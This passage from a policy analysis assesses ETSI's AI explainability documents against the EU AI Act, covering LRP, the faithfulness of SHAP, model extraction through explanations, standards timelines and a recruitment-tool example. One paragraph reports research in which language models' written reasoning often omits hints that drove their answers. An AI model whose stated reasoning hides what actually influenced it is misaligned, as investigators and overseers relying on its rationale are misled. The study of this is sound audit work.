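LRP can expose a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which ETSI cites, applied it to two image classifiers that both recognised horses accurately. The heatmap for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmap for the other, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag made the older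 classifier's decision much weaker, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the result from "car" to "horse".

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the original Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was reading the faces of his questioners and could not answer when he could not see them. The horse classifier's accuracy score did not reveal its shortcut because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures.

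The neural network had a flaw as well. It recognised some aeroplanes from the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after software had grouped the heatmaps by similarity. So a supplier that attached a local explanation to each log record might still miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands of records.

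ETSI also refers readers to the XAI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It described the programme as "not complete" in both 2023 and 2025, but this was already out of date in 2023. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews a four-year programme that began in 2017 and was ending when the paper was written. The website of XAITK, an explainable AI toolkit, gives the same dates. The error probably comes from DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, which ETSI cites and which still describes a November 2018 evaluation as a future event.

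### Whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model's output. ISO/IEC notes that an explanation for an end user can favour ease of understanding, and the factors the user can control, over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Evidence of why a system acted has to put faithfulness first, because an investigator will rely on it.

Recent tests of XAI methods have had mixed results. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared LRP with three other methods and a random baseline on models of individual biological cells. The researchers altered the inputs that each method ranked as most important and measured the effect on the output. LRP was the most faithful on every type of model they tried, but they had to select its rules separately for each type.

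Results were weaker for SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The correlation between estimated and actual importance was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SHAP also did not reliably predict whether a feature would raise or lower the result.

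Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A supplier might log this text as the rationale, but it can omit something that influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 such models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. In 11.8%, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. The pattern varied with the type of hint, and when the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both places 58.8% of the time.

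A supplier that logs a model's answers should therefore log its reasoning too. But even when the reasoning mentions a hint the model used, it may misdescribe the rest of what the model did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Written reasoning can suggest an explanation for an engineer to test by changing the input, as in the Ferrari experiment, but it falls well short of "irrefutable evidence".

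### Openness and model theft

Explanations may also help an attacker copy a model. In model extraction, the attacker sends a system many queries and uses the replies to build an imitation. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a research review, describes attacks that needed fewer queries when the replies included explanations.

The risk depends on the kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the result, such as another year of experience. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used counterfactuals to copy models built from decision trees with 100% fidelity, meaning that the copy always gives the same result as the original. In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this attack needs more exact counterfactuals than real services usually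 provide.

Magara and colleagues tested two common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, on classifiers of tabular data. Across six datasets, rankings of the most important features gave attackers no systematic advantage. Some other details in LIME's explanations did help, but attackers could reproduce them from their own data, so withholding them would offer little protection. The supplier of the job-applicant tool could therefore probably give applicants a list of the main factors at little extra risk. A precise counterfactual would help a rejected applicant more, but it would also be riskier for the supplier.

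ETSI accepts that the concern about openness is legitimate. It answers with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. ETSI extends this principle to AI and expects designers to build a system that is open but keeps "its secrets secret".

The analogy works for some parts of an AI system. For example, a supplier can publish the format of its logs without weakening the key that signs them. The analogy works less well for the model. A cipher's key is short, has no value of its own and is quick to replace, whereas a large model may have billions of parameters, and much of its value may lie in them and in the training data. If the parameters are treated as the key, every answer or explanation may reveal something about them, and replacing them means retraining the model. Treating them as part of what Kerckhoffs would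 allow to be public would let an attacker obtain them without stealing anything. ETSI does not specify which parts of an AI system correspond to the key.

More practically, ETSI suggests that the right degree of openness depends on the context. It thinks it reasonable to expect full openness "at least to the assessors" for a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The job-applicant tool's supplier could let an assessor examine the model under a confidentiality agreement while telling applicants only the main factors. ETSI wrote in 2023 that methods for protecting an open model from theft were "still under study and development", and it repeated the sentence unchanged in 2025.

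## Using the documents for the AI Act's transparency duties

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. It puts fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. In the job-applicant example, the supplier is the provider and the retail chain is the deployer.

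### Legal status

ETSI published its 2023 report more than a year before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so the report could refer only to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The 2025 specification cites the adopted law, but the citation gives the specification no extra legal effect. Neither document is a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows them gets no presumption of conformity and has to show in some other way that its system meets each article.

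TS 104 224 can still be part of that evidence. Providers of high-risk systems have to list the harmonised standards they have applied, or describe what they did instead. They could cite the specification in that description, though an authority would not have to accept it as sufficient evidence.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under the Act (request M/593), and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. In its May 2025 report on the Act, TR 104 065, ETSI acknowledges that it has started no work specifically to answer the request. An agreement lets experts from ETSI and JTC 21 attend each other's meetings. ETSI also argues that nothing should stop JTC 21 from citing ETSI's specifications, which are free to download. If a harmonised standard cited TS 104 224, the cited parts could gain some legal weight, depending on the wording.

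### Where JTC 21's standards stand

JTC 21's work is late. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes emergency measures that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. One lets a draft that wins the vote at the public enquiry be published without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition of a standard could therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

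The standards closest to ETSI's subject are the parts of prEN 18229, which is still a draft. CEN sent part 1, on logging, to its members for enquiry in May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists it as not harmonised. In September 2026, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed part 1, part 2 (transparency) and part 3 (human oversight) as under development. According to the scope in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, part 3 covers both transparency and human oversight, so anyone looking for the transparency requirements should check parts 2 and 3.

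A second logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date, but that entry is from the earlier enquiry stage.

A provider in December 2026 should not count on a finished European standard for either logging or transparency. Even a published standard would give no presumption of conformity until it was cited in the Official Journal.

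### ETSI's own mapping

In TR 104 065, ETSI goes through the Act article by article and notes which of its own documents might help. It links TS 104 224 to Articles 10 (training data), 13 (information for deployers), 14 (human oversight), 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity), 22 (authorised representatives), 25 (the supply chain) and 50 (telling people about AI). It also discusses TS 104 224 under Article 12, on logs, and quotes its own warning that recording every decision in detail could overload a system.

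ETSI cautions that conforming to a mapped document does not give "complete assurance" of meeting the intent of the article. The caution is justified because ETSI's two mapping tables are inconsistent. The table sorted by article does not mention TS 104 224 under Article 14, while the table sorted by document links the specification only to Articles 13 and 14, leaving out Article 50.

Some of the links between the ETSI documents and the Act are also weak. Article 22 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. ETSI's contribution is to make the liable party identifiable across the supply chain, but knowing who corrects errors does not meet the requirement to appoint a representative. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, setting out the information and technical access that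 the provider needs. TS 104 224 does not require such an agreement.

### Testing the mapping against the law

The table compares six duties with the 2025 specification. The 2023 report supplies less, and only as advice.

| Duty | What ETSI's documents supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV: the provider of a high-risk system writes technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance | Statement of purpose, data sources, liable parties, accuracy measures | System design, risk management, human oversight, signed test reports, cybersecurity, record of changes, declaration of conformity, plan for monitoring after sale |
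| Article 12: a high-risk system automatically logs events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor it in use | A list of the events logged, the trigger of each event, recommended fields | A duty to log those particular events; the minimum storage period of six months, which the Act sets in Articles 19 and 26 |
| Article 13: the provider gives deployers instructions for interpreting the output and using the system properly | Plain statement of purpose, published accuracy level | Foreseeable misuse, performance for particular groups, guide to the output, oversight measures, maintenance, how to read the logs |
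| Article 15: a high-risk system is appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and the instructions declare its accuracy | A duty to define and publish the expected accuracy; integrity checks on data | A way to judge whether the accuracy is appropriate; resistance to faults and attacks on the model; control of biased feedback |
| Article 50: providers tell people when they are dealing with AI and mark synthetic content; deployers disclose deepfakes | A statement in the documentation of what AI does | Any duty to notify users, mark content or disclose deepfakes |
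| Article 86: on request, the deployer explains the AI's role in a decision that harms someone, and the decision's main elements | Statement of the AI's role, log records, optional XAI methods | Any duty to explain a decision to the person affected; the reasons of the people who made it |

In a note in TS 104 224, ETSI describes the Act's logging duty as "consistent with" its own requirements, but this is only partly true. A supplier that logs only software crashes would not meet Article 12 if its system could cause harm without crashing. The Act does allow some selection, because logs only have to provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. This leaves some room for ETSI's argument about overload.

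Article 13 is for deployers, who have to act on the system's output, whereas ETSI says that its statement of purpose follows the article's intent by letting a lay person understand the system. Unlike a lay reader, a recruiter needs to know whether a score of 45 is meaningfully better than 41, and which kinds of application the model handles badly. Most recruiters are still lay people where AI is concerned, so the statement would make a good first page for the instructions.

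The gap is widest for Article 50. ETSI says that TS 104 224 addresses it "for both static and run time conditions", yet the specification contains no duty to notify users or mark content. Its statement of purpose is part of the system documentation, which a caller talking to an automated phone agent will probably never see. The Act requires the provider to design the agent so that callers learn by the start of the conversation that they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The provider of a voice assistant, one of ETSI's own examples, would probably also have to mark the spoken replies in a form that software can detect, but a supplier could complete all three of ETSI's templates without learning of this requirement.

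Providers need other sources for help with marking. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, mentions Commission guidelines on Article 50 and a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The code does not give a presumption of conformity either.

ETSI's mapping puts Articles 74 to 94 in one row, describes them all as about market surveillance, and does not mention Article 86 by name. This is surprising because Article 86 is the part of the Act closest to ETSI's idea of accounting to a lay person for an action.

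### What the documentation guidelines add

ETSI's 2025 documentation guidelines, TR 104 119, fill many of the gaps for high-risk systems. They come from ETSI's testing committee and set out what to document for Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. For Article 13, for example, the provider should cover foreseeable misuse, hardware, maintenance, the meaning of the output and performance for the people affected. For Article 14, it should explain how a person can override or stop the system and what discourages them from relying on it too much.

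For logging, the guidelines and ETSI's specification, TS 104 224, are most useful together. Only the guidelines explain how authorities can get access to logs and how to protect personal data in them. But their sample log entry contains only a time, an input number, a decision and a score, so after a software update nobody could tell from it which version had made the decision. The fields recommended in the specification include the version. Neither document gives the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

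The guidelines offer little help with Article 50, which they describe briefly in an introduction, and they have no section on Article 86. They do recommend information sheets for people affected by an AI system. The example sheet tells users of a healthcare app how it processes their data, which falls short of explaining an individual decision.

The ETSI documents also predate the EU's July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus. One of their two sample scenarios is a system that detects people near construction machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 9 to 15, and the Commission will write equivalent rules into machinery law instead. The same regulation lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, submit simplified technical documentation. Companies that do so must use the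 Commission's form, so ETSI's templates cannot replace it.

### When each duty applies

The dates printed in TR 104 065 are out of date for high-risk systems. ETSI gave 2 August 2026 as the general date and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The current dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
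| Article 50, in general | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), marking synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |
| Articles 11, 12, 13 and 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

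TS 104 224 is least useful for the article that has applied in full since 2 December 2026. The articles for which it is more useful start to apply on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 86, so the general date stands. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until then, but a cautious one would prepare now to answer requests.

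If a provider lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act applies to that system only once its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Most of the table does not apply to ETSI's main example, adaptive cruise control, because EU vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I. Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI in products covered by that section.

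### Applying the test to the job-applicant tool

The tool is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III includes AI for recruitment, in particular systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses whose date was postponed. The supplier probably can't rely on the exception for systems that only do preparatory work, even though a recruiter reads every application. That exception never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal data very likely counts as profiling. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared, so the final version is worth checking.

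The supplier was already selling the tool in 2026, so if it never changed the design significantly, it might never have to meet the high-risk duties for this tool. But it retrains the model every January, and the Omnibus does not settle whether retraining counts as a design change. Retraining on new data of the same kind might not count, but adding a score for video interviews probably would. A supplier that expects to keep developing its product should plan to meet the duties by 2 December 2027.

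On top of the completed ETSI templates, it would need to add:

- *Technical documentation.* The supplier has to describe the model's design, the risks it has identified, its tests and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It must keep the file for ten years.
- *Work on bias.* Methods for checking data quality are the one element that ETSI leaves optional, but Article 10 requires providers to look for bias and deal with it. The supplier's admission that it has not tested for age or ethnicity would be honest but probably not sufficient. The Omnibus lets it process data on ethnicity for this purpose, under strict conditions, if other data would not do.
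- *Logs of warning signs.* Besides each score, the tool should record events that suggest a risk, such as a sudden fall in the share of women near the top of the ranking. The supplier and the chain must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- *Instructions for recruiters.* These should explain what a score means and when to disregard it. They should also include the gap between men and women that the supplier found in its test.
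- *Robustness and security.* The supplier should test, for example, whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding keywords in the form.

In ETSI's liable party entry, the supplier lists the chain as responsible for errors in the past applications. This does not change the supplier's responsibility under the Act, as provider, for the quality of the data it trains on.

Article 50 probably does not apply to the tool, which neither talks to applicants nor generates content. If the supplier added a chatbot to interview applicants, the supplier would have to make sure they knew they were dealing with AI, with no waiting period. Applicants should eventually learn about the scoring anyway, because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them. ETSI's mapping marks that article as "Not directly applicable", so a chain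 relying on the mapping could easily miss it.

The chain would also have to answer a rejected applicant who used her right under Article 86. It could use the records ETSI asks for to tell her what she scored and where she ranked. It would need the supplier's help to explain which factors lowered the score. It would also need the recruiter's own reasons for not inviting her. ETSI doesn't ask for a record of those reasons, so the chain should have recruiters write them down at the time.
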